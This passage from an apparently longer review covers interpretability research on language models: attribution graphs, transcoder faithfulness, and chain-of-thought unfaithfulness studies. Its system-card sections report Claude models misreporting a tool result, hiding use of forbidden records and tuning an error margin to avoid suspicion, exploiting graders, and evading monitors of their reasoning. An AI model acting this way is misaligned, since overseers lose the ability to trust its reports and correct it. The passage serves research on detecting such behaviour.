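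Lindsey and colleagues also ran a test that needed no transcoder, in which they changed the answer the user suggested for both the cosine and the square root problems. On the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently ended at whatever number the user had suggested. On the square root problem, its reasoning sometimes wavered, but it always computed the root of 64 as 8 and reached the right answer.

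This test shows that the hint determined the answer to the cosine problem, but not how. The model could have guessed a value for the cosine without using the hint, then misstated the result of the last multiplication to match the hint. The graph shows that the hint had its effect earlier, on the made-up value for the cosine.

The graph does not explain why the model used the hint. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for flattering the user or for using hints may be involved, but these would probably act by directing attention to the hint, and the graph treats attention patterns as fixed. The researchers also had a clear idea of what they might find, whereas someone auditing thousands of ordinary answers would not know in advance which to suspect. It is unknown whether unfaithful reasoning has a common internal signature that could be detected automatically.

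### How often models disclose a hint

Behavioural studies measure how common such reasoning is without examining the model's internal activity. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint:

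disclosure rate = (answers changed to the suggested one, with the hint mentioned) / (all answers changed to the suggested one)

When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average. The figure was 39% for DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model trained to reason at length. Further training that rewarded only correct answers at first increased how often the reasoning mentioned the hint, but the improvement soon levelled off.

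In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. At least one of these arguments must be a rationalisation. The rate of these contradictions was 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the three traced cases, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

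The two studies measure different things, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks very unfaithful in one and almost perfectly faithful in the other. The first study's rate covers only cases in which a hint changed the answer, while the second's is the share of contradictions among all pairs of questions. Neither rate measures how honest the model is about its reasoning in general.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, objected in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that most hints in the hint studies are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. When METR used hints that models could follow only by working through several steps, the models' written reasoning almost always showed that they had used the hints. This fits the cosine case, where dividing 4 by 5 is easy enough for the model to do internally. It also suggests that written reasoning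 is most reliable on problems the model could not solve without it.

### A right answer credited to the wrong source

Anthropic has also used attribution graphs to investigate unexpected behaviour in a newer model before release. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes automated tests in which the model called a tool, such as a program that does a calculation, and then misreported the result. This typically happened when the result was wrong or surprising. In one test, the right answer to a maths problem was 491 but the tool returned 492, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

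A first look at the model's internal activity revealed features related to bugs and deception. Anthropic therefore investigated whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose, and built an attribution graph for the number the model gave.

The graph shows two competing mechanisms. One draws on the tool's result, where a feature for numbers ending in 92 is active, and the other on the user's message, where the active feature is for numbers ending in 91. The model had already computed the answer while reading the description of the program, before it called the tool, and this earlier answer had the stronger influence. Anthropic concludes that the model gave 491 because it attended to its own earlier computation, not because it intended to deceive.

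The number was right, but the model's statement about where it came from was false. A user who relied on that statement to check whether the tool works would miss the bug.

The features for deception became active after the model had written 491, along with features for false information and deliberate errors. Anthropic examined the same tokens with an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to describe internal activity in words. For the token after 491, its output included "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." The researchers also had the model continue the conversation as the user, and it wrote replies in which the user questioned whether the output was really 491. These results suggest that the model represented its statement as misleading after making it.

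The order of events supports the benign explanation for 491, because activity that begins after the model has written the number cannot have caused it. But the published graph does not show why the model gave its own answer more weight than the tool's. Anthropic also reports no intervention on the two features. If the explanation is right, suppressing the "ends in 91" feature should make the model report 492.

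Even if the model did not insert the number deceptively, it then internally represented its report as false and did not correct it. Anthropic has no evidence that this behaviour leads to other kinds of deception, but regards that possibility as a theoretical concern.

### Answer thrashing

The same system card describes a stranger mismatch between written reasoning and answers. During training, the model sometimes switched back and forth between two answers, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In the published example, the model has to find the area of a triangle. It derives −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but repeatedly writes 48. It writes that it keeps giving 48 by accident, and later that a demon must have possessed it. Its final response derives 24 again but gives the answer as 48.

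The correct answer is 24, but a mistake in the training data meant that the model had received a higher reward for answering 48. An attribution graph traced the answer "48" to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model processed the problem. When applied to a token of the problem statement, the activation oracle output a description of a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. Both results indicate that the model had memorised the wrong answer. They also fit what Anthropic knew about the faulty reward, and most traced circuits have no such outside check.

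The model's written calculation was correct, but it did not determine the answer. Its explanation that it was writing 48 by accident also missed the cause of the error. In both the triangle and tool-result cases, the model gave an answer that became available while it was reading the problem rather than a later one. The early answer happened to be right for 491 and wrong for 48.

Anthropic used a different tool, a sparse autoencoder, to study the apparent distress in these texts. A feature for panic and anxiety was active during answer thrashing, but also in many long chains of thought that expressed no distress. Other features, for frustration and for embarrassed admissions of error, were active in some of the episodes. The frustration feature was also active when every approach the model tried on an integral led back to the equation I = I. These features describe the model's activity during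 the episodes but, unlike the graph, do not explain why it wrote 48.

Answer thrashing has continued in later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, estimates that it occurs in about 0.01% of training transcripts, a rate some 70% lower than for Claude Opus 4.6. Wrong labels are one cause, but the model also got stuck on variable names in code, which suggests that any memorised sequence can have this effect. Averaged over 40 episodes, activity associated with stubbornness and outrage rose when the model first wrote the wrong word and returned to normal when it recovered. The model usually recovered, but occasionally it stopped and returned an empty answer.

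### Later system cards

In their internal investigations of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers relied mainly on sparse autoencoder features, directions associated with emotions and character traits, and the activation oracle, which they renamed an activation verbaliser. Anthropic does not list attribution graphs among its methods. Without interventions, the tools they used cannot establish what affected an answer.

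In one case, the researchers had told an early version of the model not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, the model ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted the number without saying where it came from. It also widened the margin of error it reported, reasoning in writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

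No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, so Anthropic considers the search an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. Features for avoiding suspicion became active later, when the model chose the margin of error. The written reasoning revealed more than the submitted answer, so a reader of the full transcript could have discovered the concealment without access to the model's internal activity. Anthropic did not observe this kind of cover-up in the final version of the model.

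Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) describes a more systematic search. The researchers gave another Claude model access to the features active in transcripts that had already raised concerns, and asked it to find places where internal activity contradicted the written reasoning. The most notable pattern was what they call knowing dishonesty. When a user asked for a description of an image but had not attached one, the model invented a description. Its reasoning never mentioned the missing image, but a "missing attachment" feature was active. In other transcripts, the model dropped a correct claim because the user objected, while a feature labelled "not legitimate" was active.

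Finding an active feature labelled "missing attachment" does not show that the model used that information, just as finding an active "Texas" feature does not in the Dallas example. The evidence would be stronger if boosting the "missing attachment" feature made the model point out that there was no image.

The same card looks for cases in which the model takes account of how its work will be graded without mentioning it. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, selected 50 random tokens from the model's output in each, and used an activation verbaliser to turn the activity at these tokens into text. Another Claude model then judged whether the text referred to a grader. In about 5% of episodes, the text referred to a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. The true rate could be higher, because 50 tokens are a small part of a long transcript,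 or lower, if the verbaliser or the judge made mistakes. The model appeared to be adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader in about 0.5% of all episodes, including some in which the prompt itself mentioned grading.

Anthropic concludes from these results that written reasoning alone may not be enough to monitor models for this kind of awareness. The hint studies of 2025 also support this conclusion, but they can detect an undisclosed influence only if researchers have planted it. The verbaliser doesn't have this limit, but the influences it finds are less certain to be real.

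Written reasoning could also mislead readers if its choice of words or punctuation contained a hidden code. Anthropic tested for this with about 9,000 maths transcripts from an earlier version of Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and a second copy on a different model's paraphrase of it. Paraphrasing should destroy most hidden codes, so the second copy should do worse if the codes mattered. The two copies performed about equally well on maths problems, so most of the useful information was probably in the readable content. The test does not detect omissions, because if the original reasoning leaves out a hint or a memorised answer, the paraphrase does too.

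Models may also be able to adjust their reasoning for a reader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that this model is among the best the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A model that can control its reasoning may not use that ability to mislead, but the ability makes an independent check on the text more valuable.

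### Training models to describe their own computation

If ordinary training doesn't teach models to describe their own processes, developers could try to train them to do so. This requires explanations known to be correct, which researchers have obtained in two ways.

One way to check a model's account of how it makes choices is to train it to choose in a known way. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices, for example between apartments, using randomly generated weights for features such as natural light and quiet surroundings. The models saw example choices but never the weights. When asked afterwards how much each feature mattered to them, they gave estimates that matched the weights fairly well. Training on correct reports made their estimates more accurate, including for choices the researchers had not trained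 them to make.

These reports were more accurate than the explanation of 36 + 59, but the questions were easier in one respect, because the models had to report how strongly a factor influenced a choice, not the steps that led to it. A model could report these influences correctly without having any information about the circuit that combines them.

The other way is to take the correct explanations from interpretability research. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned models to describe what their features represent, how changes to their internal activity affect the output, and which words in a prompt influence the answer. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of these kinds. They generally explained themselves better than other models could explain them, even when the other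 models were more capable. This suggests that a model can make some use of its access to its own activity, and does not just learn what such explanations usually look like.

Activation verbalisers are a related approach, but they do not explain how the model moved from one step to the next, and they can invent details. On the couplet about the carrot, for example, Anthropic's tool for Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the text came from a casual blog of about 2015 to 2020. Anthropic therefore trusts a concept that recurs at several tokens more than any single description.

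A model trained on the output of an interpretability method also learns that method's errors. If attribution graphs served as the correct answers in training, a model could learn to describe steps that exist only in the transcoder. Its explanations would then agree with the graph without being faithful to the model's actual computation.

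## How far the traced circuits match the real model

A transcoder may reproduce a model's activity by a different computation, so its graphs can show steps that the model does not take or omit steps that it does. Researchers can partly measure this risk by running the transcoder and the original model side by side. They can also study prompts on which the method fails, and small networks whose mechanism they already know.

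### How much the transcoder reproduces

Without the corrections that make a graph exact on its own prompt, the largest transcoder for 18L preserves the model's most likely next token on only 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that 18L completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Easier prompts would have raised the score without testing the transcoder much. The test is also strict because an error anywhere in the network can change the predicted token.

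Reconstruction error measures how far the transcoder's estimates of the MLP outputs are from the true ones, relative to the size of those outputs. It was 11.5% for 18L, the small research model, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most of the published case studies use the Haiku transcoder, whose error is nearly twice as large.

A smaller error does not always give a better graph. The joint report on replications by Lindsey and colleagues describes an attempt to fine-tune transcoders for GPT-2 so that the replacement model's predictions came closer to the original's. Fine-tuning reduced the gap between the predictions, measured by KL divergence, from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score, which counts only paths free of errors, worsened slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

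Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. A transcoder with no error would score 1 on both, even if it computed the right outputs by a method the model never uses.

Published diagrams cover less than the graphs they simplify. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of a behaviour their diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem". *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports scores for one such diagram, a hand-labelled version of the Dallas graph in Gemma-2-2B with 21 features in five groups. The diagram's completeness score is 0.70, but its replacement score is only 0.30,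 which means that most of the influence from the prompt to "Austin" passes through something outside the diagram.

### Disturbing both models

To test the links between features, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. They measured how much each later feature changed in the original model and compared this with the influence between the two features in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings rather than exact sizes, was 0.72. A value of 1 would mean that the rankings matched perfectly, and 0 would mean no relation between them. Few pairs had a strong influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse.

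This figure probably overstates how well the graphs match the model. The average includes directly linked pairs, for which constrained patching nearly guarantees agreement. The comparison also ignores signs, so it would not reveal a feature that excites another in the graph but inhibits it in the model.

A broader test covers the local replacement model as a whole, which matches the original only until something disturbs it. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both models and compared how the disturbance spread through later layers. One layer on, the two disturbances had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. The squared difference between them was about 0.4 of the squared size of the disturbance. For two arrows u and v of equal length, these figures amount to the same thing:

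‖u − v‖² / ‖v‖² = 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4

After one layer, the replacement gets the size of the change roughly right but the direction wrong by about 37 degrees. The similarity at this point ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the type of disturbance and where it began.

The discrepancies compound from layer to layer. Errors in direction grow gradually, while errors in size can become severe. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. When a disturbance makes the residual stream larger, the original model adjusts its normalisation, while the local replacement keeps dividing by the recorded number. They froze the attention patterns in both models for this test, so it does not measure any mismatch caused by changes in attention.

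Larger transcoders reproduced the model's activity more accurately, but their responses to disturbances matched the model's slightly less closely in direction and often much less closely in size. More features and more training may therefore shrink the error nodes without bringing the mechanism any closer to the model's own. Per-layer transcoders did about as well as cross-layer ones.

These results are compatible with the many interventions that worked, such as the one that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento". Those interventions changed whole groups of features, often strongly, and the researchers checked only whether the output moved in the expected direction. A graph makes much finer predictions, about the effect of any one feature on any other at any layer, and these are often wrong when the two features are many layers apart. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be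 accurate "at a very coarse level".

The successful case studies come from the quarter or so of prompts where the tools gave satisfying insight. This rate measures how often a person could learn something from a graph. It doesn't measure how often the graph was right, because a graph can be easy to read and still be wrong.

### When attention does the work

Some graphs fail because they treat attention patterns as fixed and so leave out the decisive step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku has to choose between 1776, 1945 and 1865 as the year in which World War II ended, it answers "B". In the graph, this answer comes from features on the letter B in the list of options. The graph cannot explain why the model attended to B rather than to A or C. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

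Kamath and colleagues returned to this question with the method they used on the French antonym prompt, which splits a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Before they can do this, they have to know which heads matter. For each edge between a source feature s and a target feature t in the next layer, they calculate how much of it each head h carries:

loading(h) = a(s) × a(t) × ( v(t)ᵀ M(h) v(s) ) × attention(h)

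Here a(s) and a(t) are the activations of the two features, and v(s) and v(t) are their directions. M(h) is the matrix that the head applies to whatever it moves, and attention(h) is the weight the head gives to the source's position.

A fairly small set of heads carried the edges to "B". These heads generally tend to attend to "correct answer" features, which were active on the option with 1945, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and injected them on A or C, and the model's choice changed accordingly. This fills the gap in the original graph, but error nodes still hide how the model works out that 1945 is correct.

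Kamath and colleagues also used the new method to study how the model answers when asked whether a banana is yellow. It answers "Yes", or "No" if the question says red. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear sign of this. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads' attention turned "Yes" into "No". The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. In these cases, the comparison takes place in the attention scores, which a standard attribution graph treats as given.

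Freezing attention during an intervention can make a component look more necessary than it is. In one experiment, the model was given a text about "Aunt Sally" and repeated "Sally" after a later "Aunt". To stop this, Kamath and colleagues had to edit the attention of roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to edit fewer than half as many. Apparently other heads compensate when some fail, and freezing attention prevents this.

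Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, applied attention tracing to a set of 129 two-option questions, in work that Anthropic presents as preliminary. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48% when the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm. They traced this drop to features for harm and refusal that together reduce attention to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. This result is stronger than a successful intervention on one prompt, because the same edit worked across most of the set.

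Work on attention tracing extends beyond Anthropic and beyond trained dictionaries of features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a way to find the directions that make a head attend to a token, and applies it to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for displaying what an attention head does across many texts, as researchers already do for features. This could expose labels that fit a head only on the prompt under study, a limitation that Kamath and colleagues warn may apply to their own labels.

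### Errors, silent features and groups made by hand

Error nodes can hide a whole computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled capitals and misspellings in the request. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active just before its answer. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what caused the refusal. Transcoders do worst on text unlike their training data, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use such text.

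Graphs also leave out features that something else has switched off, such as the "can't answer" features on the Michael Jordan prompt. Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph, but they must first pick it out from millions of others, for example by comparing two similar prompts. Ameisen and colleagues have only proposed a more general search, which would look for features that become active when a single other feature is suppressed.

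Researchers merge features into supernodes because single features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the contexts, and features from larger transcoders were narrower still. Because the merging is done by hand, researchers can favour groupings that fit the explanation they expect.

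Automated grouping is the main reply to this objection. Birardi and Paulo measure each feature of a graph on four or five short probe prompts about the concepts involved, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas", and record where it is most active in each prompt. Fixed rules then give each feature a name and one of four roles, and features that share both form a group. For the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, the rules sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, including "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". The replacement score was 0.53, compared with 0.30 for the hand-made diagram.

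Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by suppressing those for one answer, boosting those for another, and checking whether the model switched to the new answer. In 49 swaps that should have produced "Austin", the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and the hand-made groups 38 times. Random sets with the same number of features in each layer never succeeded. People had labelled only the Dallas graph, so the comparison between automatic and hand-made groups covers only the boosted features.

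They then tried swaps between all pairs of answers for four kinds of question:

| Question | Pairs | Success with labelled groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a certain character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a picture's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

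The success rates are generous because Birardi and Paulo count a swap as successful if any of seven combinations of groups works, and they search for a suitable strength when the default of 20 fails. Some combinations include features for the answer itself, and boosting those gives little evidence about the middle step. But the random features got the same search, so the search cannot explain the large difference. Birardi and Paulo also left attention free to respond, which makes the test harder to pass than constrained patching.

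Fixed rules prevent researchers from adjusting the groups to fit a preferred explanation, but the groups can still be wrong. The low rate for painters suggests that rules developed on state capitals work less well on some other topics. The swaps also test only the labels, not the transcoder, whose steps may differ from the real model's.

### A transcoder that skips a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates this problem in a network so small that its true circuit is beyond doubt. The researchers set the weights by hand. The network receives four inputs, a, b, c and d, each of which is 1 or −1. It has to determine whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. It does this in two layers:

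Layer 1: e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Layer 2: i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

ReLU turns negative values into zero. If a = 1 and b = −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. So e + f is 1 when the first pair differs, and g + h is 1 when the second pair does. The intermediate results e to h add up to 2, which makes the output i equal to 1, only when both pairs differ.

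The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but its second-layer features were never active. Its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly.

A cross-layer transcoder feature that reads a − b + c − d with a threshold of 3 activates only when the inputs are 1, −1, 1 and −1, because the quantity is then 4 and is at most 2 for any other inputs. The feature can write the right values of e and g to the first layer, and i = 1 to the second. The transcoder learned one such feature for each of the four combinations in which both pairs differ, plus four more for cases in which a pair does not differ, so it works as a lookup table. A graph built from it would have edges from the inputs straight to i and no path through e, f, g and h, although i depends only on those four values in the real network. Per-layer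 transcoders trained on the same data found the two steps.

The sparsity penalty favours using one early feature in place of separate features for each step. The penalty for each feature is tanh( c × ‖d‖ × a ), where a is now the feature's activation, c is a constant, and d is its decoder vectors for all layers joined into one. Suppose that c × a is 1 and each decoder vector has length 1. Two features, one for each step, have a total penalty of 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. A single early feature that writes to both layers has a joined vector of length √2, so its penalty is only tanh(√2) = 0.89. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little to its penalty, because the length grows with the square root of the number of layers and tanh never exceeds 1.

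A lookup table needs a feature for every combination, so its size can grow very quickly. With ten pairs instead of two, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations in which every pair differs. The penalty does not prevent such a large table, because it applies only to active features and a lookup table needs few of them at once. The total number of features does limit the shortcut, so computations with a few common combinations are more at risk from it than those with a huge variety of inputs.

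The evidence from real language models is weaker, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2, the researchers' cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers across layers. The theory predicts this imbalance if early features take over work from later layers. But contributors to the joint report by Lindsey and colleagues found that activity in their own transcoders generally increased with depth and dropped only in the last few layers. The imbalance seems to depend on how researchers train the transcoder.

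The two types of transcoder can also suggest different explanations of the same behaviour. Gemma-2-2B has memorised the text of the MIT software licence, and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, features for words about selling combine with features for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features are also active in other lists, and suppressing them changes the prediction from "sell" to "selling". The researchers could not find a counterpart to the verb features in the cross-layer graph, where the prediction looks like pure memorisation. Since the verb features affect the original model, the cross-layer graph evidently omits something the model uses. Memorisation could still account for most of the prediction.

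In the toy network, the transcoder removed a middle step rather than inventing one. This result therefore does not count against the "Texas" features that Claude 3.5 Haiku showed on the Dallas prompt, which appeared despite the bias towards skipping such steps. The edge straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin" is more doubtful. It looks like a memorised association, but the transcoder could also have folded a chain of several steps into one. Likewise, a graph without a middle step is poor evidence that a model has memorised an answer, and a cross-layer graph may have fewer steps than the model takes.

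Interventions protect against part of this problem. If the original model did not use the "Texas" direction, the California swap should not have produced "Sacramento". But researchers can only test the steps they know about, not those the traced circuit skips.

An intervention can seem to confirm a false shortcut. If someone suppressed the lookup feature for 1, −1, 1 and −1 in the toy network, the output i would fall, as the one-step graph predicts, but it would fall because e and g had fallen first. A better test would leave the inputs alone and erase e, f, g and h between the two layers. The one-step graph implies that i should not change, but in the real network it would always be 0. Running this test in a language model requires some idea of what the intermediate results are.

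Other tools may supply that idea. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. In their tests, it found intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. It doesn't use a transcoder, so it can't miss a step because of the sparsity penalty. A concept that the lens finds but the graph lacks would be a good candidate for an intervention.

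Researchers could also change the transcoder. One proposal is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to, which would remove the advantage of using one feature for many layers. Another is to let features write only to the next few layers. Both changes would make cross-layer graphs somewhat less compact and therefore harder to read.

### Checks against mechanisms that are already known

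The toy network is a strict test because its circuit is known for certain. In language models, the nearest equivalent is a circuit already worked out by other methods. One such circuit concerns how GPT-2 continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied this "greater than" behaviour with cross-layer transcoders, and Draye and colleagues describe the result as a replication of the known mechanism. The joint report concludes more generally that attribution graphs can recover some results found by other methods.

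The findings agree less well on addition. The joint report notes that graphs of addition show lookup-table features where other researchers found a helix, and suggests that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes. The agreement on "greater than" is encouraging, but it concerns one simple behaviour in a small, old model.

OpenAI has trained small language models in which most of the weights are zero. Each unit then has few connections, so researchers can follow a circuit in the model's own weights, without a substitute model. These models could also provide a fairer test of transcoders than a network with hand-set weights, because their circuits come from training. However, a model built to be readable may not work the same way as an ordinary one.

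Interpretability methods can also be tested on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Several methods, including sparse autoencoders and some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations even for these networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same weakness as a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Attribution graphs are also at risk, because they contain thousands of features that researchers can combine into a plausible explanation.

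The random features in Birardi and Paulo's swaps are a partial safeguard. They show that arbitrary features of a trained model do not have the effects the labels predict, but not how convincing a graph of an untrained model would look. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test every explanation against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is, which few circuit studies do.

A more radical proposal is to do without a substitute. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons in modern models are understandable as they are, and that the field misread the early evidence for superposition. For example, the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 became almost entirely readable after ordinary improvements to the architecture. If this holds for language models, researchers could trace circuits of neurons directly, without having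 to ask whether a replacement is faithful. But when Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoder features with neurons, the features did substantially better on every measure, including automated ratings of interpretability.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that a complete account of a model's mechanisms was no longer its main goal. The team now favours work that can help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It also studies models at levels of abstraction other than features and circuits.

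Part of the reason is that fully decomposing a model has proved difficult. Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to flaws in transcoders. As models improve, they do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants tools that inspect internal activity while a model is in use. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. Circuit tracing takes hours of expert work for a short prompt, so it is poorly suited to monitoring many long conversations.

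Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to safe AI development.

Anthropic now focuses more on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and already uses them in some of its monitors for deployed models. These tools can cover far more text than circuit tracing, but they do not show how one step in the model's computation leads to the next. Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.
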